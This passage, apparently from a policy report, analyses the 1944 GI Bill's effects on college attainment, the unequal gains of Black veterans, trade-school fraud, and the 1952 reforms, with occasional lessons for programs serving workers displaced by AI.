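The GI Bill would have paid a poor veteran's tuition at almost any of these colleges, so price cannot have been the only obstacle. Abramitzky and colleagues suggest that help at the age of college entry came too late to make up for earlier unequal schooling. Looking at all colleges, Turner and Bound found that the law did little to raise the college attainment of Black veterans who were likely to be limited to colleges in the South.

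### How many would have graduated anyway

The survey and the estimates together show roughly how much of the money paid for college that veterans would have attended without it. Among the surveyed white veterans born from 1923 to 1928, about 13 in 100 earned a degree on GI Bill benefits. If service and benefits added 5 or 6 graduates per 100 veterans, the other 7 or 8, a little over half, would have graduated anyway. That share depends heavily on which estimate is right.

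| Graduates added per 100 veterans | Would have graduated anyway, out of 13 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (Bound and Turner's minimum) | 9 | 69% |
| 5 to 6 (their preferred range) | 7 to 8 | 54% to 62% |
| 8 (their upper limit) | 5 | 38% |
| 9.5 (Althoff and Szerman) | 3.5 | 27% |

Years of college are a better guide to spending, because the VA paid by the year. The same 100 veterans spent about 81 years in college on benefits. Bound and Turner's preferred estimate is that service and benefits added 23 to 28 years of college per 100 men. By that estimate, the men would have completed the other 53 to 58 years, about two-thirds of the total, anyway. College accounted for about 5.5 billion dollars, or 38 percent, of the 14.5 billion spent on education and training. If the same ratio held for all veterans and every year cost the same, about 3.7 billion dollars went to years of college that veterans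 would have completed anyway.

The share is higher for years than for degrees because the law apparently did more to help students finish college than start it. Bound and Turner found proportionally larger effects on finishing than on enrolling, and Althoff and Szerman found that the share of men who left college without a degree fell. A living allowance lasting up to four years would plausibly have this effect, since it protected students from running out of money halfway.

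These estimates are rough. The survey is small, and it relies on men's memories of events 30 years earlier. The estimates rest on the youngest veterans, who were the most likely to have been heading for college already.

The larger difficulty is that the estimates compare veterans with men who had neither the war nor the benefits. A student who would have graduated in 1946 if there had been no war might, after three years in the army and with no GI Bill, have taken a job and never gone back. The sum above counts him as someone who did not need the money, even though the GI Bill brought him back to college. With the war but without the GI Bill, the share that would have graduated anyway was probably lower.

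Congress intended the GI Bill as compensation, and by that standard the money for veterans who would have gone to college anyway was not wasted. In a program meant to change what displaced workers do, money spent on people who would have enrolled anyway would be wasted. Such a program might waste less, since few laid-off workers in their forties would go to college without a subsidy. But older veterans' response to the GI Bill suggests that few would go even with one.

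## Why Black veterans gained less, and who else was left out

Most estimates of how much college the GI Bill added are for white men. More than a million Black men also served, and the law gave them the same entitlement for each month of service. Economists who have studied them agree that the law did little to raise college completion among Black men from the South. They disagree about why, and about whether Black veterans gained in other ways.

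### Fewer Black men qualified

Black men were less likely to qualify for GI Bill benefits because fewer of them served. Collins and Zimran put their rate of service about 20 percentage points below that of white men born in the same years. The military was segregated, and in 1940 it had only six Black units, with 4,450 soldiers. According to Turner and Bound's *Closing the Gap or Widening the Divide* (2002), it had to build separate housing and mess halls before it could take more Black soldiers.

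Draft boards also rejected Black men more often. In 1945, 27 percent of Black registrants aged 19 to 25 were rated physically or mentally unfit, compared with 12 percent of white registrants. Low scores on a reading and writing test accounted for a third of the rejections of Black men in 1944 and 8 percent of the rejections of white men. Men whose segregated schools had taught them too little to pass the test therefore also missed out on the benefit that would have paid for more schooling.

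### College gains outside the South

Like Bound and Turner's study of white men, Turner and Bound's study compares whole birth cohorts in the 1970 census, but it separates the men by race and state of birth. "The South" here means the seven states where segregation in higher education was most entrenched: Alabama, Florida, Georgia, Mississippi, North Carolina, South Carolina and Virginia.

| Men born 1923 to 1928 | Extra years of college per veteran | Gain in college completion | Margin of error for completion |
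|---|---|---|---|
| White, born outside the South | 0.14 | 3.2 points | 1 to 5 |
| White, born in the South | 0.17 | 6.5 points | 2 to 11 |
| Black, born outside the South | 0.30 | 5.8 points | 1 to 11 |
| Black, born in the South | −0.06 | 0.4 points | −6 to 7 |

White Southerners gained at least as much as other white men, so the region's economy can't explain why Black Southerners gained nothing. Black men from outside the South gained about as much as white men, from a much lower starting point.

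The margins of error are wide, and in this sample the difference in completion between the two Black groups could be due to chance. When Turner and Bound add men born up to 1932, the gain is 8.1 points outside the South and still 0.4 points in it, a difference unlikely to be due to chance. Because the added men were of age to serve in the Korean War, Turner and Bound tried a range of assumptions about how much that service raised college attainment. In every case, the World War II gain was more than twice as large outside the South.

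State of birth also doesn't always show where a man could study. Nearly 40 percent of the Southern-born Black men in these cohorts had moved north by 1960, about half of them during the 1940s. Some could have used their benefits at Northern colleges, so the result for men who stayed may be slightly worse than the one in the table.

Althoff and Szerman, who compare men born on either side of mid-1927, find no college gain for Black veterans. They estimate a loss of 1 point, with a margin of error from a loss of 7 to a gain of 5. That range is wide partly because their Black sample is a tenth the size of the white one, and partly because the cutoff raised the share of Black men who served by only 9 points, against 17 for white men. The per-veteran estimate divides the difference in college outcomes at the cutoff by that increase in service, which multiplies any error in the difference by about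 11 for Black men and 6 for white men.

This is good evidence that Black veterans gained fewer points than the 9.5 that Althoff and Szerman estimate for white veterans, but weaker evidence that they gained nothing. Only 3 percent of the Black men born too late for the war had a four-year degree as their highest qualification, so doubling that share would have added 3 points, which is within the margin of error. The estimated gain of 2 points for Black men outside the South is also compatible with Turner and Bound's 5.8.

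### Whether Black colleges had room

Black soldiers were more likely than white soldiers to want education or training after the war. In an Army survey of enlisted men in 1944, just after the GI Bill was announced, 43 percent of Black soldiers expressed a definite interest, compared with 29 percent of white soldiers. Before the announcement, only 7 percent of all enlisted men had planned on any education or training. The question covered training of every kind, so it does not show how many wanted college.

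Black veterans in the South who wanted to go to college had about 100 institutions to choose from. Turner and Bound report that 45 percent of the historically Black colleges had fewer than 250 students in 1945, and that none offered an accredited engineering program or a doctorate. White institutions accounted for 92 percent of college spending in the South in 1943 and 1944. Large public universities such as Texas and Alabama could expand quickly to take returning veterans, but Black colleges had little space, little money and few people to hire. At the Tuskegee Institute in Alabama, about a quarter of the veterans were married, but there was almost no family housing.

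A survey of 21 Southern Black colleges found that they turned away 55 percent of veteran applicants for lack of space, compared with about 28 percent at all American colleges. The historian Keith Olson estimated that Black colleges turned away 20,000 Black veterans. These figures may count some men twice, since a veteran who applied to three colleges and got into one could appear as two refusals.

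Turner and Bound conclude that the shortage of places held back Black veterans in the South. They say poor schooling may have held them back too, but their data cannot separate the two effects. Only a third of the Southern Black veterans in their sample had finished high school, compared with 64 percent of white veterans. When they compared states with better and worse schools, they found no sign that veterans gained less where schools were worse, but the estimates were too imprecise to be strong evidence.

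Althoff and Szerman reject the explanation that Black colleges had too few places. They divided the Southern states into those with more and those with fewer Black colleges per Black resident, and found no college gain for Black veterans in either group. They reason that if a shortage of places were the problem, veterans from the first group should have done better.

However, their test counts colleges rather than open places, and living near several Black colleges would not have helped if nearly all of them were full. The test is also so imprecise that, in either group of states, it could have missed a gain as large as the one Turner and Bound found outside the South.

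Althoff and Szerman mostly blame VA counselors, who steered Black veterans away from college. Steering cannot explain the 55 percent, because those men had already applied. The shortage of places cannot explain everything either. If all 20,000 had enrolled and half had graduated, they would have added only about one graduate per 100 Black veterans. White veterans born in the mid-1920s gained 5 to 7 per 100, though the figure for white veterans of all ages would be lower. Many other Black veterans must never have applied because a counselor discouraged them, they had no diploma, or they expected a refusal.

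This matters for any program that gives people a grant and lets them choose a school. Turner and Bound point out that advocates of education vouchers often cite the GI Bill, and that such grants work best where schools can expand to meet demand. If a town's only good nursing program is full, a laid-off clerk there with a training grant ends up on the waiting list or in a worse program.

### Vocational training instead of college

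Black veterans used the education benefits at least as often as white veterans, but were less likely to use them for college. Among those who used the benefits, 44 percent of white veterans and 22 percent of Black veterans went to college, according to the 1979 survey that Collins and Zimran cite. The survey included only 328 Black veterans, so these shares are approximate.

Althoff and Szerman estimate that service and benefits raised the share of Black men who ever completed a vocational program by 36 percentage points, from a base of 27 percent. The estimated increase is 46 points for Black men from the South, and there is no increase for white men. If these estimates are right, a large share of the Black men who served because of their birth date finished a course they would not otherwise have taken.

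The 36-point estimate is based on a small difference. Black men born just before the cutoff were 3.3 points more likely to have completed a program, and dividing that by the 9-point jump in service gives 36. A true difference of 2.3 points, well within the margin of error, would give 25. The margin of error for the 36-point estimate runs from 7 to 64 points, so the effect is fairly certain to be positive, but its size is uncertain.

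The 1970 census asked whether a person had ever completed a vocational program and listed Armed Forces schools as an example. A man who learned to repair trucks in the Army and never used the GI Bill would have answered yes. Some of the rise could therefore come from military service itself.

Two findings suggest that Army training does not fully explain the rise. The rise appears only among Black men, even though the Army mostly assigned them to labor and supply units and gave white servicemen access to a wider range of skilled jobs. It is also concentrated in the seven states where prosecutors brought the most cases against fraudulent training schools, whereas Army schools would have had much the same effect everywhere. This second result is only just distinguishable from chance.

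Turner and Bound saw little sign that Southern Black veterans got other training in place of college. In 12 Southern states, Black veterans held 7,700 of 102,200 on-the-job training places, although about a third of veterans there were Black. Both accounts can be true. Few white employers in the South would take on Black veterans for on-the-job training, but a classroom course required only a school that wanted the tuition money. The 1970 question counted classroom courses but not on-the-job training.

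The training seems to have done little to raise Black men's earnings. In the 1970 census, white men who had completed a vocational program earned 9 to 10 percent more than white men of the same age, state and schooling who had not. For Black men the difference was 1 to 2 percent, indistinguishable from zero. An extra year of ordinary schooling was associated with 9 to 10 percent more income for Black men. These are simple comparisons between trained and untrained men and include training from every period, so they are at best a rough guide to what GI Bill courses were worth.

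Direct estimates of the GI Bill's effect on Black veterans' incomes vary too much to be useful. Althoff and Szerman estimate a gain of about $1,500 in 1970 and a loss of about $4,300 in 1980.

### The sons of Black veterans

Althoff and Szerman also linked fathers in the 1940 and 1950 censuses to their sons' addresses between 1990 and 2025. Their data did not include the sons' own education, so they used a proxy, the share of men of the son's race in his neighborhood who had a college degree.

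This share was 1.4 points higher in the neighborhoods where white sons of veterans lived, on a base of 16.3 percent, and 9.9 points lower in those where Black sons of veterans lived, on a base of 10.2 percent. Althoff and Szerman calculate that the GI Bill widened the gap in college attainment between white and Black sons by 5 points, or 47 percent.

The figure for Black sons is hard to believe as it stands. It would mean that only 0.3 percent of Black men (10.2 minus 9.9) had degrees in the neighborhoods where Black veterans' sons lived. The estimated effect on neighborhood income for Black sons is slightly positive, with a very wide margin of error.

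The sample also includes only sons born by 1950 who lived with their fathers, and the researchers could match just 11 to 17 percent of Black sons to later addresses. Fathers born near the cutoff were about 22 in 1950. Men who already had a child at that age were less likely to be in college, so the sample probably misses many of those who gained most from the GI Bill. The evidence suggests that Black sons did not share the white sons' gains, but it does not establish how much worse off they were.

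### Starting conditions and returns

Althoff and Szerman used the sons to test whether Black veterans' poorer starting conditions could explain the unequal results. They split the racial gap at the birth-date cutoff into parts, without first dividing it by the share who served. White sons' neighborhoods gained 0.24 points in college share and Black sons' lost 0.95, a gap of 1.19 points.

1. They gave more weight to white fathers who resembled Black fathers in birth year, home state, home ownership, and household income and schooling in 1940. They then estimated the effect on these fathers' sons. The white gain fell by 0.12 points, which is the part of the gap due to starting conditions.
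2. They allowed for differences in how strongly a father's position carries over to his son, using rates from another study. This would have narrowed the gap by 0.14 points.
3. They attributed the remainder, 1.19 − 0.12 + 0.14 = 1.21 points, to returns, meaning that families with the same starting conditions got different results from the same entitlement.

Starting conditions therefore explain about 10 percent of the gap, and unequal returns explain the rest. Althoff and Szerman take this as evidence of discrimination and add that the gap was widest in the counties with the most Ku Klux Klan chapters.

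The 10 percent is weak evidence that starting conditions mattered little. The same 0.12 points is half of the white sons' gain of 0.24, so white families with starting conditions like those of Black families gained only half as much as white families overall. The share is small mainly because the loss for Black sons is so large, and that loss is the least reliable number in the study. The method would also count equal years of parental schooling as the same starting condition, even if one parent attended a weak segregated school and another a good white one.

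The returns figure is a remainder, so it combines everything the weights leave out, including poor counseling, full colleges, bad training schools and employers who would not hire Black graduates. It cannot show which of these reduced Black veterans' gains. Better advice would fix poor counseling, but only more college places would fix the shortage at full colleges.

### More schooling by 1950, but fewer jobs

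Collins and Zimran find a more favorable result for schooling in linked census records. Among younger men whose fathers had less than nine years of schooling, Black veterans had completed about one grade more than similar Black nonveterans by 1950, at least twice the gain for white veterans. Younger Black veterans were 8 to 16 percentage points more likely to be in school in April 1950, compared with 5 to 10 points for white veterans.

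Althoff and Szerman's design implies the opposite, a loss of 1.2 years of schooling per Black veteran and a rise of 30 percentage points in the share of Black men without a high school diploma. The estimates for white men have the same problem to a lesser degree, possibly because war jobs drew boys out of school. Some of the figures for Black men are barely possible. The share with some college but no degree falls by 11.6 points, though only 10.6 percent of the men born too late for the war were in that category. Collins and Zimran avoid this problem by comparing men of the same age.

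The weakness of Collins and Zimran's estimates is that Black men who served differed from those who did not. Before the war, future Black veterans were almost 1.5 grades ahead of other Black men, the widest lead of any group. Most of that lead disappears once the estimates account for family, place and schooling, but the Army's reading test probably also sorted men in ways that the census does not record. Part of the gain may also have come from the Army's own teaching. From 1943 it took in about 287,000 men of all races who could not read well enough to serve, and taught most of them basic skills. The benefits therefore probably raised Black veterans' schooling, but by less than one grade.

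The extra schooling did not lead quickly to jobs. In 1950, Black veterans who had left school were less likely to be employed than similar Black nonveterans, while younger white veterans were about 3 percentage points more likely to be employed than similar white nonveterans. Collins and Zimran suspect that discrimination made it harder for Black veterans to return to civilian work. Black veterans had also missed the wartime boom, which opened better jobs to Black men who stayed home. Veterans who did find work were especially likely to hold government jobs, above all in the postal service.

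The census records how many grades a man completed but not the quality of his schooling. A Black veteran could have gained a year of education at a poorly funded school and found that employers gave it little weight.

### What the benefits were worth

The political scientists Ira Katznelson and Suzanne Mettler debated this record in print in 2008. Katznelson argued that the GI Bill was highly discriminatory because Black veterans had far fewer ways to use it. Mettler replied that Black veterans benefited at similar rates to white veterans despite segregation. They disagreed largely about whether training below college level should count as a benefit.

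Mettler bases her case partly on interviews. Jacobin's *No, the GI Bill Did Not Make Racial Inequality Worse* (2023) retells the story of Gentry Torian, who fought with the all-Black 92nd Infantry Division and used the GI Bill to become a public schoolteacher. "Every black we knew used the GI Bill," his wife told Mettler. Mettler also argues that college mattered less in the postwar decades than it does now. In a passage that the advocacy group Veterans Education Success quotes, she writes that wages were unusually equal then, so men who trained for working-class jobs could earn middle-class pay.

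Black men with vocational training earned little more than those without it, which is evidence against Mettler's argument, though not decisive. The pay gap would also be small if both groups could get decent factory jobs. But in that case, the jobs raised their living standards, not the training.

Eden (2023), in *Quantifying racial discrimination in the 1944 G.I. bill*, estimated the racial difference in benefits in dollars. She estimated how much the government spent per veteran, including those who used no benefits, and then how much each benefit was worth to the person who got it, measured as the cash payment that would have left him equally well off. Suppose the VA spends $500 on a welding course for a veteran who takes it only because it is free and would have been just as happy with $200 in cash. The cash value of the course is then $200. If he had planned to pay for the course himself,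 its cash value would be the full $500.

| Per veteran, in 1944 dollars | White: spending | White: cash value | Black: spending | Black: cash value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Education and training | $457 | $278 | $522 | $227 |
| Housing loans | $135 | $117 | $128 | $103 |
| Readjustment allowances | $193 | $160 | $227 | $138 |
| Total | $784 | $554 | $877 | $468 |

The government spent about 12 percent more on the average Black veteran than on the average white veteran, but the benefits were worth about 16 percent less to him. Most of the shortfall was in education and training, where a dollar of spending was worth 61 cents to a white veteran and 43 cents to a Black one. An official who tracked only enrollment and spending would have concluded that the GI Bill treated Black veterans slightly better.

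Eden warns that the uncertainty is large, and the estimate has changed substantially. Meschede, Eden and colleagues (2022) reported in March that the benefits were worth only 40 percent as much to Black veterans as to white ones. Later that year, Brandeis University (2022) raised the figure to 70 percent, and Eden's published totals imply 84 percent. The New Republic's *Let’s Give Black World War II Vets What We Promised* still cites a range of 40 to 70 percent in support of a bill to extend GI Bill benefits to Black veterans' descendants.

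Much of the gap in Eden's figures also follows from her model. The benefits covered a larger share of Black veterans' costs, and the model assumes that with a more generous subsidy, a larger share of the spending went to things veterans would not have chosen with their own money. She had no data on refused claims, so a veteran whom the VA wrongly turned away counts the same as one who never wanted the benefit. Her figures could therefore understate discrimination.

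### Women and veterans with blue discharges

Women who had served could use the GI Bill, but they numbered only about 350,000, or roughly 2 percent of the 16 million people who served in the war. Millions of other women had worked in war industries, and many lost those jobs in 1945, but the law did not cover them. Collins and Zimran leave women veterans' later lives out of their study and say the subject deserves closer attention. The main estimates of the law's effect on college cover only men.

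Althoff and Szerman's comparison with women born around the same cutoff gives indirect evidence of what women missed. Subtracting the women's change in college education leaves white men's gain about as large, so women of the same age had no comparable gain.

The GI Bill also left out some veterans because of how they were discharged. It covered anyone whose discharge was not dishonorable, but the armed forces also issued "blue discharges," printed on blue paper, that were neither honorable nor dishonorable. They gave these to thousands of service members whom they believed to be gay, and to others they considered unsuitable. Black soldiers received a disproportionate share. In 1945 the VA ruled that a blue discharge for homosexuality disqualified a veteran from benefits, although Congress had not written that into the Act. The historian Margot Canaday, in *Building a Straight State* (2003),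 describes this as the first federal policy to exclude gay people directly from welfare benefits.

An agency running a program for workers displaced by AI would have to make similar decisions in cases the law did not clearly cover, such as whether to help a freelance translator who no longer got commissions but had not been laid off by an employer.

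## How local administration shaped the results

The federal government set each veteran's GI Bill entitlement, but whether he could use it depended on the state officials who approved schools, the counselors who recommended courses, the job offices that passed on vacancies, the employers who chose trainees and the banks that chose borrowers. Their choices are part of the reason Black veterans gained less college education than white veterans with the same entitlement. Weak oversight of schools also hurt veterans of every race, because it let bad trade schools use up their benefits.

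### The ban on federal supervision

One sentence in the education part of the Act gave local officials much of this freedom. The 1944 text barred every federal department, agency and officer from exercising "any supervision or control, whatsoever" over state education and apprenticeship agencies or over schools. The ban also covered employers, because the Act counted firms that trained workers on the job as training institutions.

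John Rankin, the Mississippi Democrat who chaired the House veterans' committee, insisted that states run the program, according to Veterans Education Success. Rankin defended segregation, and some Southern Democrats feared that returning Black veterans would use public sympathy to challenge it. Two months after Roosevelt signed the law, Harry McAlpin, who covered Washington for an association of Black newspaper publishers, warned that it contained "innumerable loopholes for states to 'rob' returning Negro veterans," as Mother Jones recounts.

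One loophole was in how schools were approved. Each state sent the VA a list of schools and employers it considered qualified, and the VA had to accept the list. The Act did not define "qualified." The head of the VA could approve additional schools, so in principle he could have let Black veterans train at a school a state had refused to approve. But the 1944 Act gave him no power to remove a school a state had approved.

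Althoff and Szerman describe committees of political appointees that let few schools teach Black veterans the standard trades. In their 1947 pamphlet *Our Negro Veterans*, which drew on surveys of mainly Southern communities, Bolte and Harris also blame state departments of education. Many of these departments assumed that on-the-job training, like schooling, would be segregated, and that the program was "for whites only."

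### Counselors and the job service

VA counselors advised veterans on their benefits. The historian David Onkst, whom Turner and Bound cite, found only about a dozen Black counselors in Georgia and Alabama combined and none in Mississippi. Yet according to Bolte and Harris, Black men made up 38.5 percent of veterans in Mississippi, 24 percent in Alabama and 21 percent in Georgia.

Althoff and Szerman quote the journalist Edward Humes, who wrote that counselors did more than discourage Black veterans who asked about college: "They just said no." The evidence that counselors steered Black veterans away from college comes mostly from accounts like this one. These accounts are good evidence that steering happened, but they can't show how many men it affected. A well-meaning counselor might also have recommended a trade course because every nearby Black college was full.

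The ban on federal supervision does not explain steering well. The ban protected schools and state agencies, but the VA employed its own counselors and could have set rules for them or hired more Black counselors. The VA had less control over about 300 extra counseling centers that educational institutions ran under contract. Federal control would therefore not have been enough to prevent steering unless the VA had also checked what its own offices were doing.

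The public job service depended on the employers who used it. Employers sent job orders to the local office, which referred people to fill them. In 1946, 24 percent of the orders that US Employment Service offices handled were explicitly discriminatory by race, according to a federal report that Althoff and Szerman cite. The true share was probably higher, because employers could turn away Black applicants without putting anything in writing. Bolte and Harris report that in Arkansas, 95 percent of the agency's placements of Black workers were in service or unskilled jobs.

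The readjustment allowance left less to local judgment, because Congress had fixed the amount and the rules were fairly simple. Georgia employers offered Black veterans between 12 and 20-odd dollars a week, and the allowance paid 20. A local office could stop a man's payments if he refused suitable work. But many of these men had done skilled work in industry or the Army, and a survey of Georgia concluded that they were entitled to keep drawing the allowance. Bolte and Harris thought that without it, Black veterans would probably have had to go back to menial jobs at 10 to 15 dollars a week. Only 15 percent returned to the jobs they had held before the war.

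### Employers, unions and lenders

On-the-job training depended on employers and on the state agencies that approved them. In March 1946, only 6 of Atlanta's 246 on-the-job programs had any Black participants, according to evidence that Turner and Bound cite. If Black veterans had filled places in proportion to their share of Georgia's veterans, they would have been in about 50 programs even if each had trained only one man. Across twelve Southern states, Black veterans held only 7,700 of the 102,200 places, while a proportionate share would have been about 34,000.

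A place in a training program did not guarantee any training. Field agents repeatedly reported that white employers took on Black veterans only as cheap labor, and Althoff and Szerman write that some employers charged veterans to work for them.

On-farm training reached even fewer Black veterans, who held 3,500 of the 28,000 places in the South, although 350,000 Black veterans had come from farms. Bolte and Harris explain that local programs usually took only men who owned or rented land, and most Black veterans came from families of sharecroppers or laborers. In many areas white landowners ran the training and had little interest in preparing Black farmers who might come to own land.

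Craft unions also decided which trained workers could practice their trade. The Army had trained more than 24,000 Black carpenters, but by 1947 no more than 5 percent of them had found work as carpenters. Bolte and Harris mostly blame the unions, which acted as hiring agents in the building trades and often shut out Black workers. Strong Black union branches, such as those in Memphis, New Orleans and Augusta, won apprenticeships for carpenters, plasterers and bricklayers. Even in the best programs, white veterans outnumbered Black veterans by about fifty to one.

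A veteran who wanted a home loan had to find a private lender. The VA then checked that the price was reasonable and that he could afford the payments. For a farm or business loan, it also had to find that his "ability and experience" made success reasonably likely. The federal guarantee reduced a bank's losses if a borrower stopped paying, but it could not help a Black veteran whose bank refused to lend to Black people, as Veterans Education Success reports many white-run lenders did. The Senate's original plan for direct government loans would have bypassed these lenders.

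It is hard to tell how many loans these refusals prevented. Eden estimates that spending on housing loans was nearly as high per Black veteran as per white veteran, so lenders cannot have shut Black veterans out everywhere. But they could still have received almost nothing in some regions, because this is a national average.

### Schools that opened to collect tuition

In vocational training, weak supervision led to a second failure, which also hurt white veterans. The VA paid schools directly, up to $500 a year per student. If a new school had no established fee, the VA could pay it a "fair and reasonable" amount up to the same limit. Veterans used up months of their entitlement but did not pay the bill, so they had little reason to care whether a course cost $200 or $500. The Century Foundation (TCF), a think tank, describes television repair schools that gave a free television to anyone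 who enrolled. Some veterans dropped out as soon as they received it.

The number of approved for-profit schools below college level nearly tripled between 1944 and 1950. Althoff and Szerman quote a *New York Times* report from February 1950 that more than 5,600 of the 8,800 had opened since 1944, which leaves about 3,200 that were already open. TCF also reports that the number of for-profit schools tripled within five years. Althoff and Szerman give a much larger increase for the vocational sector, from 100 institutions before the war to more than 10,000 by 1950, but this is probably wrong. The figure of 100 may count only a narrow group of schools. Almost two-thirds of the approved for-profit schools were too new to have a record that an official could check.

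States were poorly equipped to check the schools. A staff report for the President's Commission on Veterans' Pensions, quoted by The Century Foundation, found that many state education departments had too few staff for their ordinary work in 1944, before the GI Bill added to it. Standards for approving schools varied widely, and in some states they barely existed.

A 1949 federal audit questioned payments to 65 percent of vocational schools but led to the recovery of only $1.35 million, according to Althoff and Szerman. That is about 25 cents for every $1,000 the government eventually spent on vocational training. In January 1950 the VA reported irregular or questionable practices at 1,237 schools. Of these, 963 were for-profit, about one in eight of the more than 7,500 for-profit schools on the VA's approved lists. The much higher share in the audit suggests that many of the questioned payments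 were overcharges or errors rather than signs of a sham school.

In a message to Congress that February (Truman Library, 1950), President Truman said that the law had been "of real and lasting service" to most of the veterans who used its education and training benefits. He added that some had received poor instruction, and that a good many had trained for jobs that they were unsuited to or that did not exist.

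TCF cites an official estimate from January 1951 that only 20 percent of the 1,677,000 veterans who had attended for-profit schools had completed their courses. The rest did not necessarily give up on a bad course, since some may have left for work and some may still have been enrolled. The number of veterans who changed courses rose from 26,000 in 1946 to 546,000 in 1949.

A House committee led by Olin Teague, a Texas Democrat and wounded veteran, investigated the GI Bill for thirteen months. In 1952 it reported about 50 court cases that had ended in convictions for fraud and abuse, and about 90 more that were pending. It concluded that hundreds of millions of dollars had been "frittered away on worthless training." Waste of $500 million would have been about 9 percent of the $5.5 billion spent on vocational training. The committee found that college-level training had worked better than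 any other part of the program. Most colleges were older than the GI Bill and had reputations to protect.

Althoff and Szerman use the committee's records to connect the fraud to Black veterans' vocational training. The committee identified seven states with at least three indictments or convictions: Alabama, Arizona, Louisiana, New York, North Dakota, Pennsylvania and Tennessee. In these states, Black men born just early enough to serve were 6.5 percentage points more likely to have completed vocational training than those born just too late. In the other states, the difference was close to zero.

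This evidence is weaker than it looks because states with more trade schools would probably have both more trainees and more fraud cases, even if the trainees attended honest schools. The number of cases also depends on how hard prosecutors looked for fraud. We would expect this pattern if counselors had steered Black veterans into bad schools, but the data don't show which schools the men attended.

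### What Congress changed in 1952

Congress had already tried to fix the problem twice. In 1948 it banned using benefits for hobby courses. In 1950 it let the VA refuse for-profit schools less than a year old and restrict those where fewer than a quarter of students paid their own way. It made larger changes in the GI Bill for Korean War veterans, which the House passed 361 to 1.

The most important change was to pay the veteran instead of the school. Under the *Veterans' Readjustment Assistance Act of 1952*, a single full-time student received 110 dollars a month and had to cover tuition, books and living costs from it. A World War II veteran on the 1948 rates received 75 dollars a month, and the VA paid his tuition separately. The table shows what each man would have left after tuition over a nine-month school year.

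| School's charge for the year | World War II veteran | Korean War veteran |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | $675 | $890 |
| $300 | $675 | $690 |
| $500 | $675 | $490 |

Korean War veterans had a dollar less to live on for every dollar their school charged. This gave them a reason to avoid overpriced schools, but it also made expensive schools that were worth the money harder to afford.

The law added other checks on schools:

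- The VA could not enroll more veterans in an unaccredited course below college level at a private school if the VA or the school itself was already paying the fees of more than 85 percent of the students. If at least 15 percent were paying for themselves, the course was probably worth something to people spending their own money. Teague's committee had wanted 25 percent.
- A new course had to run for two years before veterans could use their benefits for it. Public schools were exempt, and so were established schools that added a similar course.
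- If a school charged veterans more than other students, the VA could bar it from enrolling any more of them.
- Veterans could not use benefits for courses in bartending, dancing or personality development. For photography, music or sports, they had to show that the course would help them in their work.

Congress also repaired the approval system without ending state control. It let the VA pay the salaries and travel costs of state officials who inspected schools, and handle approvals itself if a state refused to name an agency. States could also rely on private accrediting bodies from a federal list. However, the US commissioner of education used an existing list that omitted the new accrediting bodies for trade schools until the late 1950s.

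TCF reports that the for-profit sector "stopped expanding almost overnight" and credits the end of direct payments to schools. The timing fits, but the sector might well have stopped growing anyway, because the 1950 rules had already restricted new schools, the World War II program was winding down, and the Korean War produced fewer than half as many veterans. Stanley's estimates show that the Korean War GI Bill still raised college completion under the new payment method.

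Recent experience gives some support to TCF's view. The VA once again pays schools directly, up to $30,908 a year at most private schools. The 85 percent limit, the equal-price rule and the two-year rule are still in force, but schools report their own enrollment and prices. *How predatory trade schools drained $300 million from the GI Bill* (Whitlock and Tran, 2026) examined 20 federal fraud investigations, 15 of which involved unaccredited trade schools.

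One New Hampshire school charged the VA up to $14,900 per veteran for a lawn-care course that lasted at most five days. It offered the same course for $4,900 to an undercover agent posing as a civilian. The school let some civilians attend free and paid one man $300 to come so that it would appear to enroll enough civilians.

The VA replied that losses came to less than 0.3 percent of its education budget over about a decade. That figure counts only fraud that investigators pursued, and current and former VA officials told Whitlock and Tran they suspect there is far more. The return of fraud under rules much like those of 1952 suggests that paying the veteran did more to deter it than the 85 percent limit. But today's benefits are much larger, so dishonest schools have more to gain.

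State agencies still approve the schools, and many of these agencies lack the money and staff to do it well. The ban on federal supervision survives in 38 USC 3682 and, with one exception, now also protects the state agencies.

### The case for local control

The most obvious advantage of local control was speed. The armed forces shrank by more than nine million people in the year after August 1945, and the VA had no experience of inspecting schools. The Senate Finance Committee planned to have one agency answer to veterans and to Congress while existing federal and state agencies did most of the work. The committee wrote in its report that nobody wanted to put the head of the VA "in the business of education." A new federal inspectorate would have taken time to build, and many veterans would have come home before it was ready, though many state agencies weren't ready either.

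Local officials who knew the town's employers could also judge better than officials in Washington whether a trainee's job would still exist when the training ended. Bolte and Harris found that on-the-job training for Black veterans worked best in small repair and maintenance shops, where employers were more likely to judge each man on his ability. A national agency would have struggled to find and assess thousands of these shops.

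College autonomy is a stronger argument for local control. No federal official could use GI Bill money to tell a university what to teach or whom to admit. That protected segregated colleges in the South, but it also left colleges elsewhere free to admit more Black students. Veterans Education Success quotes analysts of the late 1940s who thought the number of Black students at universities in the North and West had roughly doubled, to four or five thousand. Colleges mostly did well without supervision, but most of the fraud came from trade schools that had the same freedom. A program for workers displaced by AI could therefore leave established colleges largely alone while inspecting new training companies closely.

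Local control also helped win votes. Rankin chaired the committee that handled the bill in the House, and Southern Democrats might have blocked or delayed a law that let federal officials supervise their schools. The unanimous votes for the final Act don't show whether they would have, because it already banned such supervision. If the choice was between this law and none, Black veterans were probably better off with it, since they received the readjustment allowance and those outside the South gained college degrees.

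In 1952 Congress combined state and federal control. It kept the state agencies but wrote minimum standards into federal law, paid for inspections and gave the VA a way to act when a state would not. These changes protected veterans from worthless courses but did not address racial discrimination. A state could follow all the new rules and still approve no good trade school that would admit a Black veteran.

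## Effects on earnings and home ownership under successive GI Bills

The House committee that investigated the GI Bill in 1952 thought college was the part that worked best, and economists agree that service and benefits raised white veterans' college completion. Although more college should have led to higher pay, studies of World War II veterans find small gains in pay for younger men and none for older ones. The latest GI Bill appears to have lowered the earnings of many veterans it covered.

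### World War II veterans' pay

Collins and Zimran compare the 1950 earnings of white veterans and nonveterans who were similar in 1940, excluding men still in school. Veterans born from 1922 to 1927 earned about 3 to 10 percent more than similar nonveterans, depending on where their fathers were born. Veterans born from 1910 to 1921, who were the majority, earned less, by under 3 percent.

Some of the younger men's advantage may have come from preference in government hiring rather than from training. Veterans in every group were 2 to 4 percentage points more likely than similar nonveterans to work for the government, and a separate 1944 law gave veterans preference for federal jobs. The GI Bill's farm and business loans had no visible effect on self-employment. Veterans were less likely than nonveterans to be self-employed, and nearly all of that gap was in farming.

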